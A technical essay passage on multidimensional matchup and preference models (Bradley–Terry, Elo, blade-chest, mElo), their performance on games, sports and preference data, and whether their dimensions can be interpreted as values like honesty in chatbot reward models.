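# What multidimensional matchup models from competitive games can teach about value representation

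## Ratings, cycles and what it would mean to read a dimension as a value

A matchup model is a statistical model that predicts which of two items will win when they meet. The items may be chess players, baseball teams, game-playing programs, Pokémon, or chatbot answers that a reader chooses between. The simplest models give each item a single number, its rating, and give the higher-rated item the better chance of winning. Others give each item several numbers, because some contests have no overall order, as when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

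AI researchers now fit models with several numbers per item to judgements of chatbot answers. Whether each number means something on its own hardly matters in tennis, but it matters here because people who judge answers care about things they can name and value for their own sake, such as honesty and helpfulness. If a model assigns eight numbers to every answer, one of them might stand for honesty, or it might be a by-product of the fitting that helps with prediction but has no other meaning. Telling which is the case takes some mathematics, most of which researchers worked out by studying games.

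### Log-odds, Bradley–Terry and Elo

Most of these models work with log-odds instead of probabilities. If an item wins with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even match has log-odds of 0, a 75% chance gives 1.099 and a 90% chance gives 2.197. The two sides of a match always have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign, so a 10% chance gives −2.197. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding or subtracting ratings never produces an impossible probability.

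The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn paired results into ratings. It sets the log-odds of a match equal to the difference between two ratings:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j

If a player rated 1.5 meets one rated 0.4, the log-odds are 1.1, so the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952. Researchers have since applied it to journal citations, animal behaviour, wine tasting and the choice of fonts.

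The Elo rating system used in chess, named after Arpad Elo, is a close relative of the model. It uses a different scale, on which a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance for the favourite. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system updates ratings. After each game, it subtracts the predicted probability from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a fixed step of 16 or 32 points, and adds the product to the player's rating. With a step of 32, a favourite with a 91% chance gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat. If the 91% is right, gains and losses cancel over many games and the rating settles.

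Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings. Adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so match results cannot show how strong a player is in absolute terms.

### What one number per item cannot represent

A matchup matrix is a table of the log-odds for every pair, with a row and a column for each item. The diagonal is zero because an item is an even match for itself. Swapping the two items flips the sign, so the matrix is skew-symmetric. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the name "match-up function" for the same object. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) also allows the entries to be expected winnings, or the probability of winning minus one half.

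Because of the sign symmetry, half of the table repeats the other half, so ten items have 45 separate matchups. A Bradley–Terry model of these items has nine free parameters (ten ratings, minus one because the overall level is arbitrary), so it cannot reproduce many of the possible tables.

These include every table with a cycle. Suppose the model favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. The three log-odds, r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A, would all have to be positive, but they add up to zero whatever the ratings are. Hamilton and colleagues give the same condition as a product rule. For any three items, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance of the three opposite results.

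Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. In the real game the right move always wins, which makes its log-odds infinite, so it is easier to use a softened version in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time.

| Log-odds of row against column | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 2.197 | −2.197 |
| Scissors | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| Paper | 2.197 | −2.197 | 0 |

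The log-odds around the cycle add up to 6.59 instead of 0. All three matches go the favoured way with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and all three go the other way with probability 0.1%. Each move wins as often as it loses overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out that such ratings have no predictive power for any pair. Data with cycles are called intransitive, and Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, expect such data especially in games that involve several skills or strategies.

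A single rating can also fail where there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games with a clear order that Elo gets wrong. For example, player 1 might beat each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best player. But if everyone plays everyone once, player 1's expected total is 1.1 wins and player 2's is 1.4, so Elo ranks player 2 first. A second number per player would improve the predictions here, but that improvement would not be evidence of a cycle.

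### Two numbers per item

The smallest repair is to give each item two numbers, which makes it a point on a flat surface. For items x = (x1, x2) and y = (y1, y2), the model sets

advantage of x over y = x1·y2 − x2·y1

This is the cross product of the two points, and it changes sign when x and y trade places, as a matchup score must. A pair of coordinates that works this way is a plane, which researchers also call a disc game or a subspace. The blade-chest model, which researchers tried on StarCraft and tennis results, has an equivalent version.

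Strang and colleagues express the advantage geometrically as the distance of x from the origin, times the distance of y from the origin, times the sine of the angle from x to y. For given distances, the advantage is greatest when the two points are at right angles as seen from the origin. It is zero when they lie in the same or opposite directions, or when either is at the origin, so an item at the origin ties with every other item.

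Rock-paper-scissors fits exactly in one plane. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) places the three moves on a circle, 120° apart. With rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°, each move has an advantage over the next one anticlockwise equal to the squared radius times sin 120°. For a 90% win, that advantage must be 2.197, so the squared radius is 2.197/0.866 = 2.537 and the radius is about 1.593. Rock is then at (1.593, 0), scissors at (−0.796, 1.379) and paper at (−0.796, −1.379). Rock's advantage over scissors is 1.593 × 1.379 − 0 × (−0.796) = 2.197. Scissors has the same advantage over paper, and paper over rock.

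The Bradley–Terry model is one particular arrangement of points in such a plane. Give every item the coordinates (r, c), where r is its rating and c is the same non-zero constant for all of them. The advantage of x over y becomes

r_x·c − c·r_y = c(r_x − r_y)

With c = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and all the points lie on a straight line that misses the origin. If c were zero, the line would pass through the origin and every match would be even. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) derives the same description from the table itself. Two columns of numbers, one of them all ones, generate the whole Bradley–Terry matrix.

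Bertrand and colleagues prove that, borderline cases aside, the position of the origin determines whether the items in a single plane form a cycle. If the items surround the origin, as the rock-paper-scissors triangle does, one cycle runs through all of them. Otherwise, the plane puts them in a consistent order.

On the Bradley–Terry line, a higher r is better against every opponent. In a general plane, raising x1 by one unit changes the advantage over y by y2, which helps against opponents whose second coordinate is positive and hurts against those whose second coordinate is negative. This makes it hard to read a single coordinate as a value like honesty, because most people who want an honest answer want it regardless of the alternative. Strang and colleagues accordingly interpret whole planes as trade-offs rather than interpreting single coordinates.

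### Why a good fit says nothing about meaning

One plane can't reproduce every table, but a sum of n/2 planes (rounded down) can exactly reproduce any skew-symmetric matrix for n items. Each plane has a weight that gives its share of the total, and keeping the k heaviest planes gives the closest approximation, by squared error, that k planes can achieve. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from finite tables to essentially every symmetric two-player zero-sum game. Some models rate overall skill separately and use planes only for the cycles, but they use the same mathematics.

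The result holds wherever the numbers came from, so a good fit alone is no evidence that a plane means anything. Five planes will perfectly reproduce a ten-item table of random numbers, as long as the table keeps the sign symmetry. Correct predictions of matches the model has not seen are better evidence, since random numbers would give it no basis for predicting them. Such predictions show that the data contain a pattern, but not what the pattern is about.

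Even the number of planes can depend on the scale. If four players have Bradley–Terry ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their matchup matrix needs one plane in log-odds but two when its entries are win probabilities minus one half. The second plane adds no information about the players. It appears because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear.

Conversely, several values may leave no trace in the number of planes. Suppose judges mark each answer for honesty, helpfulness and brevity, weight the three marks in a fixed way and lean towards the answer with the higher total. If the log-odds follow the difference in totals, a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with one number per answer, even though the judges used three values. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out that, in games, a list of skills with fixed weights likewise reduces to an ordinary Elo rating. Bertrand and colleagues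 show that in the standard decomposition, where the planes are at right angles to each other, at most one plane can put the items in a consistent order, and all the others are cyclic. So that decomposition cannot give honesty one plane and helpfulness another, with more of each always being better.

### How comparisons train reward models

Bradley–Terry ratings entered chatbot training through the reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Human or AI annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then modify a language model to output a single number and train it to score the preferred answers higher than the rejected ones. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the preferred answer scores 2.197 higher, that probability is 90% and the penalty is 0.105.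 If it scores 2.197 lower, the probability is 10% and the penalty is 2.303. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most common way to train a reward model. Its users make only modest claims for it as a model of human psychology. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature", and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

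The hope that extra dimensions represent values comes from how much a single score leaves out. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. A model with more numbers might separate some of these again. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies planes to chatbot answers in its General Preference Model, and says that each pair of dimensions can capture an aspect such as helpfulness, correctness or style. That is possible, but the mathematics of planes does not make it likely.

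The judgements are another reason for caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the confident answers in the data were mostly true, a dimension that tracks confident tone would look very much like truthfulness.

### Four tests for calling a dimension a value

A dimension should pass all four tests below before anyone calls it a value. Without some standard, "value" would mean no more than "a number that helped". These tests are provisional and not established in the field.

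1. The data determine the dimension. In statistical terms it is identifiable, which means that no other setting of it predicts every match equally well. The gap between two Elo ratings passes this test and the overall level of the ratings fails it. The separate coordinates of a plane are at risk for a similar reason, since turning all the points about the origin together changes no prediction.

2. The dimension recurs when researchers refit the model, whether from a new random start, on another half of the data or with a different selection of items. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that the coordinates in the standard decomposition depend on how much weight each type of player has in the population, even when the rules of the game stay the same. If "honesty" turns into something else after a developer adds another batch of prompts, the label described the batch.

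3. The dimension tracks an attribute that somebody measured separately from the match results. For Pokémon this could be the creature's type. For chatbot answers it could be the length, or the number of false statements that fact-checkers found. Reading the ten highest-scoring answers and then choosing a name for what they share is much weaker evidence, because almost any ten answers share something.

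4. Changing that attribute alone moves that dimension and not the others. An experimenter could insert a false statement into an answer while keeping its length, tone and layout. A dimension that stands for honesty should respond, and the rest should stay where they were. Tracking an attribute is not enough here, because attributes tend to occur together. If longer answers also contain more correct facts, a dimension that responds only to length will correlate with accuracy as well.

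The attribute must also be something people care about for its own sake. A dimension that tracks answer length could pass all four tests, and its developers would understand it well, but it would measure length rather than a value.

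## StarCraft, tennis and baseball: what extra dimensions gained in prediction

If a fitted dimension stands for something that affects results, including it should improve predictions of matches not used to fit the model. Researchers have tested this on video games, sports, food preferences and elections by comparing the Bradley–Terry model with models that give each item several numbers. The extra numbers helped a lot in a few games and very little in most other data. Where they did help, researchers rarely identified what each number stood for.

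In 2005, Causeur and Husson published an early model of this kind, which represents each item with two numbers. Gu, Duan and Kashima write in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison* that Causeur and Husson tried it only on very small datasets. Much of the later work builds on the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016 in *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data*.

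### The blade-chest model

Each item has a rating r and two lists of d numbers, which the model treats as two points in space. The blade is the item's attack and the chest is its weak spot. An item has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. In the distance form of the model,

log-odds that i beats j = |blade_j − chest_i|² − |blade_i − chest_j|² + r_i − r_j

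where the bars stand for the distance between two points. Rock-paper-scissors fits with d = 2. Put the three chests at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and put each move's blade on the chest of the move it beats. When rock meets scissors, rock's blade touches scissors' chest, while scissors' blade is one side length away from rock's chest. The log-odds equal the squared side length, so a side of 1.482 gives rock a 90% chance.

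The inner-product form replaces the distances with products:

log-odds that i beats j = blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i + r_i − r_j

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With d = 1, the first two terms are the cross product in a single plane, with blade and chest as the coordinates. A model with d dimensions therefore adds up d of these cross products, one per plane, plus a rating. Gu and colleagues write that the inner-product form always predicts better in practice.

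Multiplying out the squares shows that the two forms can express exactly the same tables. The distance form equals twice the inner-product terms plus terms that each depend on only one item, which the ratings can absorb. But the points end up in different places, so a drawing of blades and chests depends on which formula the researcher chose as well as on the data.

Chen and Joachims fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that maximize the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the actual results. They subtract a penalty on the blades and chests from this sum to limit overfitting. If every item's blade equals its own chest, the vector terms cancel in both forms and only the rating difference remains, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. A strong penalty pushes the fit towards this case.

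They also prove that the model can reproduce any matchup matrix if it has as many dimensions as there are items. One construction gives item i a chest with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and a blade equal to half of row i of the matrix. The product of blade_i and chest_j is then half the entry for i against j. The product of blade_j and chest_i is half the reverse entry, which has the opposite sign, so the difference is the full entry. (Half as many planes would be enough, as the general result on skew-symmetric matrices shows.) This construction just copies the table into the blades, so the seventh coordinate of a blade would mean "half the advantage over item 7" and nothing more general.

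### StarCraft against Dota 2 and tennis

The model did best on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight each other. Chen and Joachims used two sets of results, one with 4,381 players and 61,657 games and the other with 2,287 players and 28,582 games. Its accuracy, the share of games in which the predicted favourite won, was about 5 percentage points higher than with Bradley–Terry.

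That gain required far more than two dimensions, which makes the fitted numbers hard to interpret. The larger dataset has about 28 games per player, but a blade-chest model with only 14 dimensions already gives each player 29 numbers (14 for the blade, 14 for the chest and a rating). The data can't determine all of these numbers, so the fitted values depend heavily on the penalty. The predictions may still be good because they combine all the numbers, but there is little reason to trust any single one.

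Extra dimensions barely improved accuracy for 757 teams in Dota 2, a five-on-five video game, or for 742 professional tennis players. Chen and Joachims offer bracket seeding as one explanation. Tournament organisers keep the strongest players apart until the late rounds, so many matches pair a clear favourite with a much weaker opponent, and a single rating predicts those well. If that is right, the small gain reflects how players were paired as well as how tennis works.

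The model recovered a full table of matchups between 35 characters in the fighting game Street Fighter IV. This confirms that the fitting procedure works, but not that the fitted numbers mean anything. The paper plots and interprets the fitted points only for toy games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the rules determine what the plot should look like. It does not identify any of the StarCraft dimensions with a skill or a style of play.

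### Sushi, films and election candidates

Chen and Joachims also tried the model on people's rankings of sushi, films, jokes and election candidates, and found small gains. These rankings are closer than match results to judgements of chatbot answers, because in both cases a person compares things that do not play against each other.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended the blade-chest model by giving each item a single list of numbers and learning two matrices for the whole dataset. One matrix determines how two items' numbers interact, and the other turns each item's own numbers into an overall strength. The blade-chest model is a special case of this model. The extension makes individual numbers harder to interpret, because their effect depends on matrices that differ between datasets. It also improved accuracy very little.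 On a set of 100 kinds of sushi, accuracy was 65.82% for Bradley–Terry, 65.91% for blade-chest and 65.93% for the new model, whose score varied by about half a percentage point between data splits.

Gu and colleagues replaced the separate blades and chests with a matrix of limited complexity, fitted with a neural network. Their gain in predicting Pokémon battles was the largest in this group.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Cyclic share reported | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Blade-chest (inner product) | Gu and colleagues |
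|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 10 | 100,000 | 0% | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Sushi B | 100 | 25,000 | 26.9% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 1,682 | 139,982 | 0.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Election A17 | 13 | 21,037 | 8.2% | 51.9% | 53.1% | 56.0% |
| Election A48 | 10 | 25,848 | 0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Street Fighter IV | 35 | 5,000 | 23.9% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
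| Dota 2 | 757 | 10,442 | 97.6% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Pokémon | 800 | 50,000 | 78.6% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 89.5% |

The first row is evidence against crediting the last column to cycles. Sushi A has no cycles, so a simple ranking can identify the right favourite in every pair. The new model still scored a point higher than Bradley–Terry, which must be due to how the models were fitted. Gu and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the neural network. The baseline is also unstable. On Sushi B, Duan and colleagues got 65.8% from plain Bradley–Terry with a different split of the data, slightly more than the 65.6% that Gu and colleagues got from their best model.

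The reported shares of cycles also call for caution. Duan and colleagues, who introduced this count, did not correct the observed results for chance. Sushi B has only about five comparisons per pair, so chance could reverse the favourite in many close pairs. If coin flips decided the favourite in every pair, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic on average. The 97.6% figure for Dota 2 cannot describe the whole table, because at least 96% of the pairs of teams never met.

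On the other hand, accuracy can understate what a model has learned. If favourites win only 55% of the time, even a perfect model scores 55%. In a five-player example from Duan and colleagues, a model without cycles picks the wrong favourite in two of eight pairs. Those two pairs rarely play, so the mistakes only lower its accuracy from 66.7% to 64.6%, but they would matter to anyone betting on those pairs.

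### Baseball: adjustments for pairs of teams

Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, gave up coordinates altogether. Their model adds an adjustment for each pair of teams to the usual difference in ratings:

log-odds that i beats k = r_i − r_k + θ_ik

A positive θ_ik means that team i does better against team k than their ratings suggest, and θ_ki has the opposite sign. If every pair had its own unrestricted adjustment, the model could reproduce any table of pairwise results. Spearing and colleagues therefore allow only a few distinct skill levels and adjustment sizes. With one size, each pair's adjustment is plus that size, minus that size or zero. Rock-paper-scissors needs one skill level and one adjustment size.

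The fitting procedure estimates the number of levels from the data, with some help from prior assumptions. It tries many versions of the model by reassigning teams and pairs and by splitting or merging levels, and it spends more time on versions that agree with the data and the assumptions. This gives a probability for each number of levels instead of a single best guess.

The baseball analysis covered the American League, which had 14 teams from 2010 to 2012 and 15 from 2013 to 2018. Teams in the same division meet about 20 times a season, and other pairs five to seven times. For 2018, the results favoured a single size of adjustment. The prior probability that the plain Bradley–Terry model was right was 14%, and the data reduced it to an estimated zero. The data were much less informative about skill. The estimated number of skill levels was about eight, with a 95% range from 4 to 12, which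 is close to the prior assumption.

They fitted each model to a random 70% of a season's games and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. They measured log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving each side a 50% chance scores 0.693. In 2018 their model improved on that baseline by 0.073, compared with 0.046 for Bradley–Terry and 0.048 for blade-chest. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every favourite a 69% chance would do about as well as their model, and one who gave 65% would match Bradley–Terry. Over the nine seasons, their model's total improvement was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry, while blade-chest's was only about 1.2 times.

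Another model in the comparison, published by Makhijani and Ugander in 2019, has coordinates that look more like values than a plane's coordinates do. Each item has an odd number of attributes, items compete on each attribute separately, and the item that wins on more attributes wins overall. More of an attribute always helps, but cycles can still occur. Suppose A scores 3, 1 and 2 on three attributes, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. If the higher score always wins, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three attributes. In baseball, this model's total improvement was about 1.3 times that of Bradley–Terry. Spearing and colleagues did not try to name the attributes.

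The size of the baseball gain calls for some caution. The test games come from the same weeks as the training games, so the experiment measures how well a model predicts missing results within a season, which is easier than forecasting future ones. If a team loses several games to one opponent because a pitcher is injured, some of those losses may be in the training data and others in the test data. The models also leave out home advantage, although home and away games were nearly balanced.

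The simpler model's main benefit is that a baseball fan can understand it. In 2018, the adjustment for Baltimore against Tampa Bay was 0.78, with a 95% range from 0.36 to 1.22. This made Baltimore's odds about twice what the teams' overall strengths would suggest, and Baltimore won 11 of their 19 games despite ranking lower. The model also moved Tampa Bay from sixth to fifth place, because the team's frequent games against one awkward opponent no longer counted so heavily against it.

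It does not explain why Baltimore did well. Spearing and colleagues expect that experts in a sport may be able to match some of the groups to styles of play, but they did not test this. Each adjustment also applies to a pair of teams, whereas honesty would be a property of a single answer. For two teams that have never met, the model has only its prior assumptions. That would be a serious problem with chatbot answers, since judges never compare most pairs of answers.

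*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* also objects that Spearing and colleagues measure each adjustment as a departure from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, when cycles distort that fit too. The adjustment for Baltimore could therefore change with the choice of baseline, even if the predicted chance of winning stayed the same.

Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, also use a small number of groups, but they group players instead of pairs. As *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the procedure, each player has an ordinary Elo rating and a set of probabilities of belonging to each of several categories. A table records how much each category gains or loses against every other. After a match, the program updates the ratings in the usual way, draws a category for each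 player from the probabilities, and corrects the table using the part of the result that the ratings did not predict. A reader can see directly from the table that, for instance, category 2 does well against category 5, but still has to find out what the members of category 2 have in common. Lin and Wu report that the method is most practical in games without complex team line-ups.

### A model without a fixed number of planes

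Blade-chest users must choose the number of dimensions, and their search for the best fit may stop at an inferior solution. Lee and Chen (Yunxiao Chen, not the Chen of the blade-chest model) avoid both problems in a June 2026 version of their work. They look for the matchup matrix that makes the observed results most likely, subject to a limit on the sum of the plane weights. This limit allows a few strong planes and many weak ones. The optimization is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is optimal.

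Lee and Chen also prove that the average squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most proportional to C/√m, where C measures the complexity of the true table and m is roughly the number of opponents per player. Quadrupling the number of opponents halves this bound. They show that no other method can improve on this rate in general. The basic result assumes that all pairs are about equally likely to meet, which is not true of seeded tournaments, but a version with a different rate holds without that assumption.

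This guarantee is for probabilities, and a good estimate of the probabilities does not by itself give a good estimate of the coordinates. Lee and Chen also have a result for the players' coordinates, but it requires a fixed number of planes with weights of similar size, and a much larger share of pairs that have met. In their StarCraft II data, which cover 1,958 players, only 1.9% of pairs had met in the training games. Among 723 tennis players, 6.4% of pairs had met.

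The results follow the same pattern as in 2016. In StarCraft, the model correctly predicted the winner in 76.6% of test games, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In tennis, it scored 65.2% against Bradley–Terry's 65.8%, so the ability to represent cycles made predictions slightly worse. Lee and Chen suggest this is because StarCraft players can choose between many kinds of unit, while changing rackets or shoes makes little difference in tennis. They add that professionals may have to be good at everything because opponents soon exploit any weakness. Cycles might be more common among amateurs, but nobody in this line of work has tested this.

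Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity, which they define as requiring that a stronger opponent is always harder to beat. A triple can violate this rule without being a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and C 75% of the time, while C beats B 60% of the time. The order is A, C, B, but A does better against C than against B, so the triple counts as a violation. In a table of 1,958 players with a favourite in every pair, at most about 25% of the triples can be cycles. Most of the violations must therefore be of the milder kind, and a better fit in StarCraft is only weak evidence that the game resembles rock-paper-scissors.

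### Forecasting the next game

Lee and Chen's model and the models in the baseball comparison ignore match dates. But players improve and decline, and a real forecaster knows only the past. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) therefore went through eight datasets chronologically and predicted each game from the earlier ones.

They first tested whether the Bradley–Terry model was correct. They fitted ratings to half of the games, then fitted a new Bradley–Terry model to the other half with the first ratings as an extra input. If Bradley–Terry were correct, the first ratings would not improve the fit by more than chance. This test did not reject the model for two of the eight datasets, so they tested those two again with different extra inputs, and then rejected the model for all eight.

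Even so, single ratings mostly gave better forecasts. The table shows the log-loss of ordinary Elo, vector ratings (which use the inner-product formula without a separate rating) and a method that tracks each pair's win rate.

| Data | Items | Games per item | Elo | Vector ratings | Win rate of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
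| Go | 426,105 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 | not reported |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Vector ratings beat Elo in Go, but TrueSkill, which like Elo gives each player one main rating, beat both with a score of 0.6321. The one clear success for vector ratings is Hearthstone, a card game in which the items rated are types of deck.

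The StarCraft result is surprising because Lee and Chen took their games from the same website and found a gain of 5 points. But they used one version of the game and far fewer players. They also fitted all the training games together, with a complexity limit tuned on separate games, whereas Tang and colleagues updated the vectors after each game. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time, so the extra dimensions in StarCraft may be real but too hard to learn from one game at a time.

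In *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) trained a neural network to pick up cycles, using a graph whose points are players and whose arrows are past results. The network predicted 65.7% of matches correctly and did not beat Weighted Elo, a variant of the standard rating system. A forecast that combined the two was significantly better than Weighted Elo alone, and there was some indication that the gain was larger in matchups that involve cycles. Tennis results may therefore contain a weak signal that single ratings miss.

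Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, studied 5,135 professional games. None of their models allows for cycles, but they tested whether more information about each team improves prediction. A simple model that used each team's lasting strength, its recent results and the order of picking characters predicted results as well as a more elaborate model that used statistics from past games. Both beat a Bradley–Terry model based on recent form alone. The improvement came from adding a stable measure of overall strength rather than more detail about how each team plays.

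### How much data extra dimensions need

Tang and colleagues explain their results by splitting a method's total loss into two parts. One is the loss its best fixed setting, chosen with hindsight, would have had. The other, which they call regret, is the extra loss from having to learn that setting along the way. Vector ratings reduce the first part because they can represent more tables, but they increase regret because there is more to learn. With few games per player, regret dominates.

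They checked this with 100,000 simulated games. Elo did better when there were 1,000 players with about 200 games each, but the more complex methods could overtake it when there were 100 players with ten times as many games each. When players' strengths changed over time and players of similar rating met more often, vector ratings got much worse, while Elo held up reasonably well.

All the simulated tables had a consistent order, with no cycles, but they did not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. As in the three-player games that Elo ranks wrongly, extra dimensions can help just by correcting the shape of that formula. A researcher who saw only the improvement might therefore look for a second skill that does not exist.

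Vector ratings did slightly worse than Elo on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, even though that dataset has by far the most comparisons per item in the table. Its items are whole language models, so a model that is more honest on some questions and more helpful on others still has only one vector. Individual answers might differ in more ways, but each appears in too few comparisons to learn a separate vector for it, so a preference model has to compute the vector from the text.

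## Game-playing programs: separating overall skill from cycles

Planes can improve predictions just by correcting the shape of the Bradley–Terry formula, so a fitted plane may mix overall skill with real matchup effects. One remedy is to first remove overall skill from the matchup matrix, then fit planes only to what is left. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to evaluate game-playing programs. The method suits programs because researchers can run as many games as they like between every pair to measure its win rate.

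Such a split could also help with reading values, because the rating would capture the qualities that are always good to have and the planes would hold only trade-offs. But this works only if the leftover part contains cycles and stays the same when the pool of items changes, and later work casts doubt on both conditions.

### Averages, curl and the remainder

An item's rating is the average of its row in the matchup matrix, including the zero against itself. If A_ij is the log-odds that i beats j and there are n items,

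r_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_in) / n

remainder for i against j = A_ij − (r_i − r_j)

Every row of the softened rock-paper-scissors table averages zero, so the remainder is the whole table. If a table follows the Bradley–Terry model, the remainder is zero everywhere.

The curl of three items is the sum of the log-odds around the loop they form:

curl of i, j and k = A_ij + A_jk + A_ki

The curl is 6.59 in softened rock-paper-scissors. The name comes from vector calculus, where curl measures how strongly a flow circulates. The remainder for a pair is the average curl of the loops through that pair, taken over all n items k, so Balduzzi and colleagues call it the cyclic component. They show that a single rating per item can exactly reproduce a table if and only if every curl is zero.

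Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, adds the overall-skill and cyclic parts back together. It has the same formula as the inner-product form of blade-chest, but its planes only have to approximate what the ratings leave unexplained. With one plane, each player has a rating and two coordinates. After a game, mElo updates the ratings as ordinary Elo does, with a step of 16. It also moves each player's point in the plane, with a step of 1, in the direction that most quickly reduces the prediction error.

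Fitting planes to the whole table at once would sometimes approximate it more closely with the same number of planes. Balduzzi and colleagues still recommend taking the rating out first, because people readily understand average performance. They give no reason for interpreting the planes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to chatbot answers.

### Eight Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo with one plane on seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed win rates, which was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo. The table of win rates for the eight programs has 56 off-diagonal entries, so the typical error per entry was about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 for mElo. The log-loss, which is on a different scale from the baseball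 figures, was 1.41 for Elo and 1.27 for mElo.

Three of the programs form a cycle. One AlphaGo variant relies on a value network, which evaluates positions, and another relies on a policy network, which generates candidate moves.

| Match | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo beats policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
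| Zen beats value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, and mElo gets all three right. However, eight programs have only 28 pairings, and mElo fits them with up to 18 independent parameters, compared with seven for Elo. mElo was therefore almost certain to fit much more closely, and the paper describes no test on pairings left out of the fit.

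Balduzzi and colleagues don't say what the two extra coordinates measure in Go. They suggest that planes can uncover "latent skills", and they extend the method to programs that attempt tasks instead of playing each other. The ratings then become each program's average skill and each task's average difficulty, and the remainder shows which programs do unusually well on which tasks. They describe the resulting dimensions as latent abilities and latent problems but don't name any. Other researchers have since tried to name planes in poker and Pokémon.

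### An ordered game with a cyclic remainder

Bertrand and colleagues object that a game can have a clear order even when its log-odds are not additive. In a simpler game from their three-player family, which also includes the one Elo ranks wrongly, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a 73% chance (log-odds of 1). A is best, C is worst and there is no cycle.

A's row of the table is 0, 1, 1, so its rating is 0.667. B's row is −1, 0, 1, so its rating is 0, and C's rating is −0.667. These ratings put the players in the right order, but they predict log-odds of 0.667 for A against B and for B against C, and 1.333 for A against C. The table gives log-odds of 1 for all three matchups, so the remainder has to account for the differences.

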